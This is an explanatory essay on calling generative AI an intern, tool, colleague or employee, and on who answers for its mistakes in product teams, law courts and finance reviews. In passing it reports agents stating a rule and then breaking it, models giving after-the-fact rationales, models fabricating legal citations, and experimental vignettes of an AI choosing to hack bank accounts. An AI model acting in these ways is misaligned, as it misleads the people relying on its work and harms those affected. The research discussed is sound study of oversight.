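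As creative partners, the models mostly returned ideas the team already had. When asked for needs missing from a customer's list, a simulated psychologist rephrased "anxiety concerning safety" as a "need for security and control". The team had more success with unlikely experts. An imaginary specialist in agricultural technology proposed vertical gardens and hydroponics for the car, which were impractical but prompted useful discussion, though an imaginary quantum physicist mainly put the word "quantum" in front of ordinary features. The concerns here were the lack of originality and the time the team spent sifting out repetition.

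For the junior researcher role, the team used commercial analysis software with built-in AI to study how drivers and passengers point things out to each other. The software saved a lot of time by transcribing the recordings within minutes at roughly 90% accuracy. Its notes were much worse. In one, it reported concern about the capacity of a memory card because it had treated the moderator's remarks as research data, a mistake a human assistant would be very unlikely to make.

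The software's findings were plausible but very general, and it didn't link them to the moments in the recordings that supported them. St. Gray and colleagues couldn't confirm a surprising finding without redoing the analysis. They would have expected a human junior to bring the evidence and defend the argument when challenged, but with the software they could only generate another answer.

This first-hand account comes from three people using models that are now old, and some of the trouble arose because they couldn't give feedback on the product's notes. Newer models may well give better answers about Charles and his tools, but those answers still wouldn't show how the model arrived at the original story, since it may be composing a plausible reason afterward. Zhou and colleagues' agents stated a rule and then broke it, so even a plan written beforehand is weak evidence of what an agent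 did. A reviewer is better off asking for something she can inspect, such as the passage, the calculation or the point in the recording.

### Has the model outgrown the comparison?

Nielsen objected to the intern comparison for a different reason. He thought the models were becoming too capable for it. The comparison had suited early 2023, he thought, when by his estimate the best model was at the level of a smart high-school graduate. By September 2024 he found it limiting, and he expected it to become misleading once the models of 2025 matched a smart college graduate. He argued that people who thought of the model only as an intern would miss the chance to use it as a teacher or coach.

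He made an exception for analysing qualitative usability studies, which he expected to stay at intern level until 2027. The Nissan team's experience with a similar analysis is consistent with this, although their tests ended in March 2025. His argument also largely fails to address the other problems, since a model can become much more capable and still not retain a correction from last month.

The developer Kikkupico later made a stronger claim, which *Why Calling AI Your 'Intern' or 'Colleague' Is Limiting* summarises. Kikkupico argues that the intern comparison creates a "capability ceiling" because people who expect poor work write requests that assume incompetence. They then either check so much that they lose the time they saved or stop checking altogether.

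The point about requests is plausible, since someone who only asks for rough drafts won't discover that the model can also find weaknesses in a finished report. The point about checking is harder to assess, because if the comparison can lead to both too much review and none, it doesn't help much in predicting what a particular user will do. Kikkupico also says that models don't improve from feedback within a session, which is too sweeping because Guo and colleagues found improvement on variants of a corrected task.

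The growth in capability is easier to document. METR times skilled people on each of its tasks and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human expert needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance is one half. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

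By this measure, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the second figure reflects the limit of the test, and the model's own limit is unknown.

A long horizon also doesn't make an agent reliable. By definition, an agent is predicted to fail half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and that failure rate would be alarming in a person whose work nobody checked. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score most of them. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged the overall quality of their work.

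METR describes its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge could do in two hours, but the people it timed were professionals who averaged about five years of relevant experience. Dupont's comparison with a senior developer on a perpetual first day therefore fits these tests better than the comparison with an intern.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Few human interns could do that work, so "intern" can't refer to a beginner's level of skill here.

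The word "intern" seems to refer to the agents' rank. OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents produced. People also had to step in often, as they would with real interns. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. These figures come from OpenAI's own automated classification of its staff's sessions and leave out cases with an uncertain outcome.

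The title "intern" also marks a stage on the way to a more senior role, since OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A human intern would reach that role partly by learning on the job, whereas OpenAI will presumably meet its goal by building more capable systems.

Readers may still take "intern" literally. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* said the system would do "menial tasks", an odd description of several days' skilled research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* called it "a parallel execution layer around human researchers", which is probably closer to how OpenAI uses it. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday, and some researchers had four or more agents working at once.

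### Reviewing work the user could not have done

People who supervise interns can usually do the work themselves, and often faster, but users of generative models often can't. Mollick, for example, couldn't have written the Python programs he asked for.

Suppose the budget memo includes a section on whether the new contract counts as a lease under accounting rules, and the manager is not an accountant. She can still check that the section uses the right annual cost, that the contract contains the terms the section mentions, and that the accounting rule exists and is described correctly. She can also recalculate the totals. But she can't tell whether the memo applied the wrong rule or overlooked an exception.

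Omissions are the hardest errors for a non-expert to find, because nothing on the page looks wrong and the reader has to know what should be there. In Public Service Division's *IF AI Was Your Intern*, a human intern in Singapore's public service recalls that the team had to catch "what AI didn't know it was missing".

The manager could try the model on a contract that the auditors have already classified. If the model got it wrong, that would be a useful warning. A correct answer would reassure her less than one from a person would, because a model can solve one problem and fail on a similar one.

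Tests can replace some expertise. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the coding agents fixed most of the flaws in their code after seeing which security tests had failed, and a user who couldn't read the code could have given them the same results. But someone with expertise had to write those tests. The flawed code had passed the ordinary tests, which checked only whether the program did its job.

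Kretz and Steinhagen suggest that reviewers of AI-assisted code ask whether the person submitting it can explain the change without consulting the AI. If that person can't, someone else should look at it. The Nissan team similarly asked colleagues who knew the technology and the policy to vet a model's scenarios for the car industry in 2029. The manager can take the lease question to an accountant. She has already checked the figures and the quotation, so she can ask specifically whether the rule applies and whether the memo has missed another one.

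## Who answers for the model's mistakes under each comparison?

A person who uses a tool answers for what she makes with it, an intern's supervisor answers for the intern's drafts, and a colleague answers for his own work. A generative model can't answer for its work as a colleague does, because it has no job to lose and no money to pay a fine. Suppose a finance manager signs a budget memo for a new contract that a model recommended, and the contract costs her company an extra 36,000 a year. If she says the model recommended it, she may be right about the cause, but she hasn't identified anyone who can correct the mistake.

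Professionals who discuss this with researchers mostly agree that a person should answer for the result. Participants in experiments divide the blame between person and machine, and the split depends heavily on the scenario they read. Courts have so far held the lawyer who signed the document responsible.

### Tools and teammates at three technology companies

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026), in *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies for about an hour each. The Oxford researchers asked them to describe occasions when they had used, restricted or rejected a language model. The distinction between tools and teammates emerged from the answers; the researchers didn't bring it up themselves. They then showed summaries of the patterns they had found to 15 of the interviewees, whose comments helped them arrive at five dimensions.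 Their "teammate" corresponds to the colleague framing.

| Dimension | Model as a tool | Model as a teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Decision authority | A person decides, and the model suggests or drafts | Shared or hard to trace, because the model contributes to the reasoning |
| Accountability ownership | Clearly a person's | Spread out or disputed |
| Oversight strategy | Explicit review, checkpoints and limits on the task | Hard to write down or enforce |
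| Error interpretation | The tool has a limitation, or someone misused it | Nobody is sure whose error it is |
| Organisational acceptability | Often fits the existing rules | Often disputed or delayed |

The other four rows seem to follow largely from decision authority. A software engineer said, "If it's suggesting things and I'm still deciding, that feels fine," and added that being accountable meant being able to stand behind the decision. A user-experience researcher said people get nervous once the model starts to feel like a collaborator, because "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore".

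The budget memo shows how the rows on oversight and errors might work in practice. If the finance department treats the model as a tool, it can require somebody to compare the text with the table before approval. When a false claim gets through, either the model has a known weakness or somebody skipped the check, and the department knows what to fix. But if the manager and the model worked out the recommendation together in an hour-long conversation, there is no obvious point at which to review the model's work. The manager could blame the model for misjudging the contract, and whoever set up the model could blame her for not noticing.

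Some participants said they delayed or avoided using capable systems because they couldn't establish who would be accountable. Others changed the model's role by narrowing its task or adding review steps until a person was visibly in control. An applied AI engineer said the breakthrough came from making the role clearer rather than making the model better.

The teammate framing did work for brainstorming and early design. Another software engineer found it useful when the exchange felt like brainstorming with a fellow engineer, as long as everyone understood that the final reasoning was the person's own. Little depends on a brainstormed idea until somebody decides to use it, so a person naturally takes responsibility for it at that point. In these cases, people talked to the model as a teammate but kept the clear accountability shown in the table for a tool.

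The study doesn't show that the word "teammate" makes accountability unclear. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a tool as under clear human control and a teammate as having shared or ambiguous agency, so unclear accountability is nearly part of their definition of a teammate. People may also have chosen the word after noticing that nobody was in charge. The paper doesn't report how many participants held each view, and all of them worked for large companies with established rules for approving products. A start-up or a hospital might handle accountability differently.

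The researchers also relied on what people said about their decisions and didn't watch anyone review a model's output. Still, these designers and developers said they became warier, which is interesting given the worry that people who think of a model as a colleague will relax. But they were deciding whether to build a model into a product or process, which is different from routinely reviewing its drafts.

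### Why product managers keep the accountability

Ulloa and colleagues studied product managers at Microsoft, who connect business goals and users' needs with the work of engineers. Between April and June 2025, the researchers emailed a survey to 5,111 product managers in one division and received 885 replies (17%). They interviewed 15 respondents and, with permission, examined usage logs for 731.

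The researchers used the interviews and written answers to build a framework of what product managers consider before delegating a task. It has three parts: identity, accountability, and personal and social dynamics. Each can operate at the individual, team or organisational level.

Identity is about whether the task is central to how people see their profession. A former journalist refused to dilute their writing voice with AI, whereas participants readily handed over formatting and meeting summaries. The social part includes colleagues' attitudes and pressure from above. One participant felt discouraged by "anti-AI" teammates, while a quarter of the people managers reported pressure from leadership to increase AI use.

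Product managers hesitated to give a model work such as specifications, where an error could have serious consequences, because of concerns about accountability. One respondent had handed over a regular newsletter to a model and described the model as "now responsible", adding "but I am still accountable". The newsletter goes out under the respondent's name, so any mistakes reflect on that person. Another wrote that a human who makes a terrible mistake may go to jail, but an AI "doesn't care". A third wrote that "accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors", a line Ulloa and colleagues used in their title.

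The newsletter example uses a distinction from project management, where the responsible person does the work and the accountable person answers for it. The definition of delegation that Ulloa and colleagues take from earlier research includes transferring responsibility for a task's outcomes, but this respondent transferred only the writing.

The product managers held this view without agreeing on a comparison. In the survey, 69% saw Microsoft's Copilot as a tool and 38% saw it as a thought partner or teammate. Since these add up to 107%, at least 7% chose both. The percentages don't show whether people who chose "teammate" felt any less accountable, which would be more useful to know here.

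Feeling accountable, or agreeing that a person must remain accountable, also doesn't guarantee that someone checks the work. Of the product managers who didn't manage other people, 67% said they were aware of ethical problems such as bias and misinformation, but only 49% said they regularly did anything to reduce them. One participant complained about colleagues who had "very clearly used GenAI without revising" and left others to improve the result.

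Even respondents' answers about how often they used generative AI correlated only moderately with the logs (0.37), perhaps partly because the survey asked about generative AI in general and the logs covered one Microsoft product. Microsoft also sells these tools and urges its staff to use them, so the respondents had unusual experience with them and perhaps unusual reasons to sound responsible about using them.

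### When a bank employee works with an AI

A reviewer's own sense of accountability doesn't determine how others will judge her. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested this in four online experiments with 1,801 participants. Each participant read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a second employee or an AI system. An investigation found that the pair had made a mistake, but the story didn't indicate which partner had caused it.

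Participants divided responsibility between the two partners on a slider from 0 to 100. A higher score meant more responsibility for the employee, and 50 meant an even split. Some imagined themselves as the employee, while others judged someone else.

| Mistake, and the person judged | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending, participants themselves | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
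| Falsified client finances, another employee | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers, another employee | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay, participants themselves | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| Discriminatory lending, an employee called Jo | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| Discriminatory lending, participants themselves | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The first experiment had 302 participants, and the one about unaffordable loans had 296. The rows about falsified finances and wrong file numbers come from one experiment with 602 participants, and the last two rows come from another with 601.

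In every comparison, people put more responsibility on the employee when the partner was an AI. It made no significant difference whether the mistake was serious, such as falsified finances, or minor, such as a filing error. Participants still assigned the AI between 35 and 52 points on average, and in the first experiment those with an AI partner gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility. Their answers also varied more than those of participants with a human partner, with a standard deviation of 33 points against 24.

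Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. They argue that people see the AI as bound by its instructions and safeguards, and the employee as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In the experiment with 602 participants, ratings of who was freer to act accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12.2 points separating AI pairs from human pairs. But participants gave those ratings after they had divided the responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. The researchers also tested for another explanation and found no evidence that people held the AI less responsible because they thought it lacked a mind.

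The experiments have important gaps. The slider offered no way to blame the bank, the company that sold the AI, or the executive who bought it. The researchers didn't preregister the studies, so they hadn't publicly committed to an analysis in advance. Every participant with an AI partner read that the employee had "teamed up" with it. No version had the employee use the AI as a tool, so the results can't show whether describing it as a teammate shifts the blame.

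### When the AI chooses to do wrong

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) obtained a different result with stories that stated who had decided what. They recruited nearly 700 people in Britain and the United States for five experiments about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party heavily without excusing another.

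An experiment with 159 participants used two versions of a story. In one, a user asked an AI to make money, and the AI chose to do it by hacking. Participants gave the AI an average blame score of 74 and the user 50. In the other, the user explicitly ordered the hacking, and the scores were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. The effect sizes were 0.48 and 0.96, but they compare ratings given by the same people, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the loan experiments. The AI did the hacking in both versions, so participants evidently gave more blame to whoever chose it.

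However, people blamed a human more for the same choice. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts, the person's blame score was 94 and the AI's was about 25.

Another experiment divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. Each version had 80 participants, and the average blame scores were as follows.

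| Who chose the hacking | User | Language model | Agentic tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered it | 93 | 48 | 50 |
| The AI chose it after an innocent request | 28 | 70 | 79 |

The gap between the language model and the agentic tool was statistically significant only when the AI had chosen the hacking. People still blamed the agentic component even though it was called a "tool", but the word was only a label for part of the system and wasn't a test of the tool framing.

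The user's score of 28 after an innocent request is also much lower than the 50 in the earlier experiment, where the AI was a single system. Participants similarly rated the user as less of a cause when Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the security tests, even though that version also mentioned that the user had left the AI unsupervised. The person who starts the process may therefore seem less responsible when more parties are involved. A company that describes its agents as a team of specialists might produce the same effect, but no experiment here tested this.

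The two teams' results are compatible. In the loan experiments, nobody knew who had made the mistake, and people tended to blame the human. Participants in the hacking experiments did know, and they mostly blamed whoever had chosen to do wrong. Carro and Lagnado report that earlier research is similarly mixed. For instance, people blamed automated systems more than humans in studies of self-driving cars, but in a farming scenario they blamed a robot less than a person or a corporation for the same decision.

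The budget memo falls between the two sets of stories. The model wrote the false sentence, but the manager had the table that contradicted it. None of these experiments included a reviewer who missed an error despite having the evidence in front of her, which is the situation that matters most for people who check a model's work.

### Why a reviewer and an outside observer may disagree

In the last experiment by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants who imagined themselves working with an AI took 56 points of responsibility, while those judging Jo in the same position gave Jo 64. With a human partner, the scores were 45 and 55. People judged themselves more leniently than Jo by a similar margin in both cases, so the AI didn't cause the difference. Psychologists have long found that people explain their own failures differently from other people's.

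A real reviewer also knows things that an outsider doesn't. The finance manager knows that she had twenty other documents to approve that afternoon and that the memo read convincingly. A director who investigates six months later sees a false sentence, a table that contradicts it and the manager's signature. The director also already knows where the error is, which makes it look much easier to find. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the signature shows the director that the manager had formal authority, but not how much real authority she had.

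People can sincerely blame the model for an error, but they can't discipline it or recover money from it, so someone else has to answer for the error. The law decides in advance who that will be.

### Supervision as a legal duty

Lawyers have relied on other people's drafts for centuries, and their professional rules address the practice in some detail. In the United States, the American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the states adapt into binding rules. Rule 5.1 covers the supervision of other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers the supervision of assistants who aren't lawyers, such as paralegals.

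Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, apply these two rules to generative AI. A supervising lawyer risks breaking them by letting staff use a model without making sure that the staff know it can fabricate cases and that they check its output. On this reading, the lawyer is supervising the employee who uses the model. Nobody has to decide whether the model itself resembles a paralegal, because the lawyer's other duties already cover what it writes.

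Those duties include competence, and in 2024 the ABA issued Formal Opinion 512 on what competence requires of lawyers who use generative AI. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) summarises its main points. Lawyers should reasonably understand a tool's capabilities and limitations, and should verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They may check less if earlier testing has given them a reasonable basis for relying on the results.

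A partner similarly checks an associate's work less closely once it has proved sound. But a model's performance is so uneven that a lawyer would have to test it on something very close to the task at hand before checking it less.

The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the court rules, effective 1 June 2026. Part 161 allows lawyers and parties to use AI to prepare court papers without disclosing it. The stated reason is that their existing duties apply to everything they submit, "regardless of whether AI tools were used". Some other courts require disclosure. According to Restrepo and colleagues, the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, for example, requires it on the first page of any brief prepared with generative AI.

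In a notice about Part 161, the New York State Unified Court System (2026) told lawyers that they must "carefully review" AI-assisted papers and "independently ensure" that they contain no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Williams points out that this wording comes from a model rule that individual judges may choose whether to adopt, so it does not automatically apply to every case in the state. The judge's choice matters less than it might, because an older rule, 22 NYCRR 130-1.1a, already imposes duties on every lawyer or party who signs a paper.

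The older rule also applies to people without lawyers. A tenant who asks a chatbot to draft her answer to an eviction claim is responsible for the paper she signs, even if she has no legal training and can't afford a lawyer. The intern comparison is especially unhelpful to her because it casts her as the supervisor of work she couldn't do herself and may not understand.

### The English court and the trainee

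The English High Court explicitly used the comparison with a junior in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, decided in June 2025. Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025) reports that a law centre represented the claimant, who was challenging the council. A solicitor ran the case with help from a paralegal and instructed a barrister to argue it. The papers cited cases that didn't exist. According to the New Law Journal (2025), the barrister was a pupil, meaning she was still in training.

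The barrister Edge (2025) explains in his summary of the judgment that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on research that someone else did with AI. The judges said that lawyers already have this duty when they use a trainee's or pupil barrister's work, or something they found by searching the internet.

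The judges drew the same conclusion from comparisons with a junior and with a tool, so they didn't need to decide which one AI resembles more. Both comparisons concern only the lawyer's duty to check. They don't imply that AI makes the same kinds of mistakes as a trainee or that a lawyer should look for errors in the same places.

The solicitor hadn't written the false citations, but the court referred him to the solicitors' regulator, which was to look at how he responded when the other side raised the problem and what he had done to check the barrister's competence and experience. A lawyer may therefore have to justify relying on someone at all, as well as failing to catch the errors. The ABA's advice to understand a tool's limitations before using it has a similar effect.

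The court considered a second case of false citations at the same time and decided against contempt proceedings in both. But it listed what lawyers could face for submitting false material, from orders to pay costs to referral to the police. It also warned that in future it would ask whether people in leadership positions had met their own responsibilities. In *Professional conduct and AI*, the law firm Burges Salmon argues that commentators should focus on the people who use AI, because the decision concerns their conduct.

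### Excuses and sanctions

*Mata v. Avianca* made this problem famous in 2023, when a New York federal judge sanctioned lawyers over a brief that cited six court opinions invented by ChatGPT. According to Restrepo and colleagues, lawyers in the early cases commonly claimed not to know that an AI could make things up, or said they had taken it for something like Westlaw, a database of real legal authorities. They had compared the model to the wrong kind of tool. Since 2024, a series of ethics opinions has made it much harder to plead ignorance.

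Blaming a junior has worked no better. In a Massachusetts case that Restrepo and colleagues cite as a failure of supervision, a senior lawyer tried to blame "interns" for fictitious citations from AI. In New York's *Ader* decision, a lawyer eventually admitted using AI and said he had verified the results but must have missed some errors. Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* reports that the judge considered reliance on research by others, including AI, no valid excuse for false citations. The same reasoning would rule out the excuse that the model was a trusted colleague.

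Such incidents have continued. Williams, writing in 2026, reports that a database of AI hallucinations in legal cases held more than 2,293 incidents. The count doesn't show how many ended in a sanction or what share of AI-assisted filings contain such errors.

According to Restrepo and colleagues, courts have imposed sanctions when the errors were numerous or serious, or when the lawyer responded evasively. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a federal judge in Colorado identified nearly thirty defective citations in a single brief. The lawyers in *Mata* vouched for the invented cases after the court had questioned them, and the judge found that they had acted in bad faith. In *United States v. Cohen*, by contrast, the court declined to impose sanctions because nobody had established bad faith. Restrepo and colleagues cite *Fletcher v. Experian*, a 2026 federal appeals court case, as evidence that judges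 can rely on existing duties without any new law for AI.

A lawyer who signs an unverified draft is always answerable for it, but she won't always be punished. Her conduct after someone finds an error can matter as much as how the error got into the draft.

### Answering for errors that are hard to find

Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, thinks these rules rely too much on human review. He separates errors that appear in a document, such as an invented case, from omissions, such as a binding decision that the model failed to mention. A lawyer can catch invented cases by looking up every case in a brief, but she can find a missing one only by redoing the research she used the model to avoid. One New York judge has said that a major problem with AI-generated papers is that they ignore binding appellate decisions.

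Williams also objects that the rules leave the evaluation of AI to the people least able to do it, since lawyers must understand a tool's limitations without good evidence of what they are. Earlier studies found that general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly, and that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17% to 33%. These figures describe particular products at particular times, and Williams notes that the methods differed too much for a fair comparison. The state bar association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks aren't available.

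His criticism applies more to some duties than to others. New York's model rule mainly concerns fabricated material, which a careful person with access to a legal database can detect. Omissions are a problem for the broader duty of competence, and they were a problem before generative AI, since a partner who reads a junior's memo can't see what the junior missed either. But the partner can ask which databases the junior searched and why she stopped, and the junior's professional reputation depends on answering honestly.

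In a newspaper column, Ng and Ng argue that AI changes professional review, which traditionally involved a preparer and a reviewer, each answerable for a different part. A model in the preparer's role bears no consequences if the work is wrong. They compare the reviewer to a chef who has to approve a finished dish without knowing what went into it. They conclude that the reviewer must examine the evidence and assumptions closely enough to make the judgement her own.

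This is an opinion, offered without data, but it describes the legal position fairly well. That position can also require time-consuming checks. The finance manager would have to open the supplier's quotation and the present contract as well as read the memo, and a lawyer would have to run at least one search of her own for cases the model left out. Calling the model something else wouldn't save either of them much of that time.

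## Does calling the model an employee change how carefully its work is checked?

Calling the model an employee probably makes little difference to how carefully most managers check its work. Wiles and colleagues asked managers to review documents with planted errors and varied what they were told about who had drafted them. On average, managers reviewed documents attributed to an "AI employee" about as accurately as those attributed to an AI tool. Managers whose companies already list AI agents on organisational charts did worse when the drafter was called an "AI employee", but this finding comes from a much smaller group and is less certain than most press coverage suggests.

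### How the experiment worked

The participants came from the survey of human-resources and finance managers that produced the figures on organisational charts. About a week after the survey, 857 of the 1,261 respondents returned for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed a simple attention check, which left 813. Human-resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget documents. Each had 20 minutes to flag errors in as many of five documents as possible.

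The researchers randomly assigned each manager one of three introductions to read before starting. In the finance version, the tool group read that they had drafted the budget documents with an AI tool they had only recently begun using. The AI employee group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, "your AI employee", which had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organisational chart. The third group read that the drafts came from Alex, a human who had also joined the team six months earlier, after a similar job at another company.

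Everyone reviewed the same documents, so any difference between the groups beyond chance should come from the introductions. But the introductions differed in more than the word "employee". The managers in the tool group had supposedly produced the drafts themselves with unfamiliar software, whereas those in the ALEX-3 group were approving a draft from an established member of the team. The experiment can't separate the effects of the name, the six months of service, the place on the chart and the change of author.

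After the review, the managers could ask for somebody else to check the documents too. Nearly all did when nothing was at stake, so the researchers asked again with a reward at stake. A manager who requested another review gained three tickets if she had caught fewer than half the errors, but lost three if she had caught more than half. The researchers also asked each manager to divide 100 points of responsibility for the documents among herself, her team, the AI system, the organisation's leadership and anyone else.

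### What the managers caught

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager flagged. Precision is the share of her flags that pointed to real errors. A manager who flagged every line would have perfect recall and terrible precision, so neither number is enough by itself. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

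Suppose a set of budget documents contains 10 errors. One manager raises 8 flags, 4 of them correct, so her precision is 0.50, her recall is 0.40 and her F1 score is 0.44. Another raises 6 flags, 3 of them correct. Her precision is also 0.50, but her recall is 0.30 and her F1 score is 0.375. The scores differ by about 0.07 because the second manager missed one more error.

Here are the main results for the tool introduction and the changes when managers read about ALEX-3 instead.

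| Measure | All managers: tool | All managers: change with ALEX-3 | Agents already on charts: tool | Agents already on charts: change with ALEX-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Asked for another review, with tickets at stake | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59 | −1.5 | 51 | −9 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 14 | +3 | 19 | +8 |

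Across all managers, none of these changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the change in F1 score, meaning the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a drop of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03. A small effect on the average manager is therefore still possible, but a drop of 0.07 is very unlikely.

That larger drop did appear among managers whose companies list AI agents on their organization charts. Their F1 scores fell by 0.069, or 16%, when they read about ALEX-3. They also became 44% more likely to request another review and shifted some responsibility from themselves to the AI. Managers at other companies scored 0.015 higher with ALEX-3 than with the tool, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

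These figures come from the March 2026 draft. Wiles and colleagues published a newer version in July, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports the same 16% drop from the July version.

The managers missed most of the errors whichever introduction they had read. With the tool introduction, they caught 41% on average. Managers with agents on their charts caught 37% with that introduction, and the ALEX-3 introduction lowered their rate to about 30%. A company that stopped using the word "employee" might recover those seven points, but its managers would still miss more than half of the errors if they worked as these managers did, with about four minutes per document.

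The F1 score measures how accurately managers flagged errors, not how they read. Krass describes the 16% drop as a reduction in "monitoring intensity", but a lower score could come from skimming, stopping early or misjudging what counts as an error. Precision fell along with recall in the subgroup, from 0.70 to about 0.62, so a larger share of these managers' flags were false. This is consistent with careless reading but doesn't prove it.

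The managers' own accounts wouldn't have revealed the problem. In the survey, 66% of those with agents on their charts agreed that they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of the others. After the experiment, the researchers asked managers to rate from 1 to 5 how much knowing the source had affected their review. Among managers with agents on their charts, the average ratings for ALEX-3 and the tool differed by only about 0.04.

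### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues explain the subgroup's results by how people assign responsibility. A manager expects to verify a document she drafted with a tool, but a mistake in an employee's draft seems like the employee's fault. A company can discipline a human employee but not an AI one. The researchers use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between whom people hold responsible and who can be held to account.

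The researchers invented an example agent called Heath Ledger, which works in accounts payable. It matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts a short memo about any discrepancies and recommends whether to pay. It has a job description and monthly performance reviews, but a human manager must approve every payment. If a wrong payment goes out, the manager might blame Heath Ledger, although only she or someone else at the company can be held responsible for it. One real manager told them that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

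Wiles told HCAMag that someone who makes an error in a spreadsheet thinks of the error as her own, but if she started calling the spreadsheet Steve, she might eventually become convinced that Steve had made it.

Managers with AI agents on their organization charts assigned the AI 19 out of 100 responsibility points when they thought of it as a tool and about 27 when it was described as an employee called ALEX-3. No one could make the AI answer for its share under either description, so the scores give a rough idea of how much responsibility is left with no one accountable for it. Calling the AI an employee seems to widen this gap, which already exists when it is called a tool.

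This explanation differs from overconfidence in the model. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, a manager gains less from reading if she trusts the source, but also if a good decision is worth less to her, perhaps because somebody else will take the blame for a bad one. The experiment's results fit lower personal stakes better than greater trust. Managers in the subgroup were no more confident about signing off ALEX-3's work than the tool's (they were about 0.1 points less confident on a five-point scale, a difference well within chance), and they more often wanted a second reader.

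HCAMag also reports a version of the trust explanation, in which managers assume their organisation wouldn't have assigned them a bad AI employee. If this were the main reason, we would expect managers' confidence to rise.

The evidence for lower stakes is still indirect. Managers divided up the responsibility after they had finished reviewing, so some who sensed that they had done badly may have shifted the blame. People can also apparently blame the AI more and still check its work as well as before. At companies with 1,000 employees or fewer, managers assigned about 5.5 more points of responsibility to ALEX-3 than to the tool and about 5.8 fewer to themselves, but their F1 scores hardly changed.

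Wiles speculated in a New York Times interview, reprinted in The Star as *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work*, that managers could blame the technology team or the executives who wanted AI employees. The draft does not support the part about executives. In the subgroup, managers who read about ALEX-3 assigned slightly less responsibility to leadership than those who read about the tool.

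### Why the human employee matters

Managers with agents on their charts probably didn't score lower with ALEX-3 because people relax whenever a subordinate drafts something, since managers didn't also miss more errors in Alex's work. Across the whole sample, managers scored almost exactly the same with Alex as with the tool. Among those with agents on their charts, the estimated score was about 0.05 higher with Alex, and they asked for another review less often.

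This result fits poorly with the theory's claim that managers check an employee's work less because the employee can take the blame. If that were true, they should have checked Alex's work less too, since he could be disciplined and was therefore easier to blame than ALEX-3. As another explanation, Wiles told the New York Times that people who manage humans tend to feel that a team member's mistake is "on me", so they check the work closely, but they don't feel this about an AI employee.

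That account fits the responsibility scores reasonably well. In the full sample, managers assigned themselves 56 points when Alex had drafted the documents and 59 when they had used a tool. The tool received 14 points, most of which went to the manager's team when there was no AI to blame. But the question had no separate option for Alex, so "my team" may have included him. Wiles also offered the explanation after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested separately.

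The scores also conflict less than they first appear to with the loan experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, in which people gave a bank employee more responsibility when the partner was an AI than when it was another human. Wiles and colleagues mainly compare an AI employee with an AI tool. When their results are used to compare an AI employee with a human one, managers in the full sample took about two more points of responsibility themselves with the AI. That difference is in the same direction as the loan experiments but too small to mean much.

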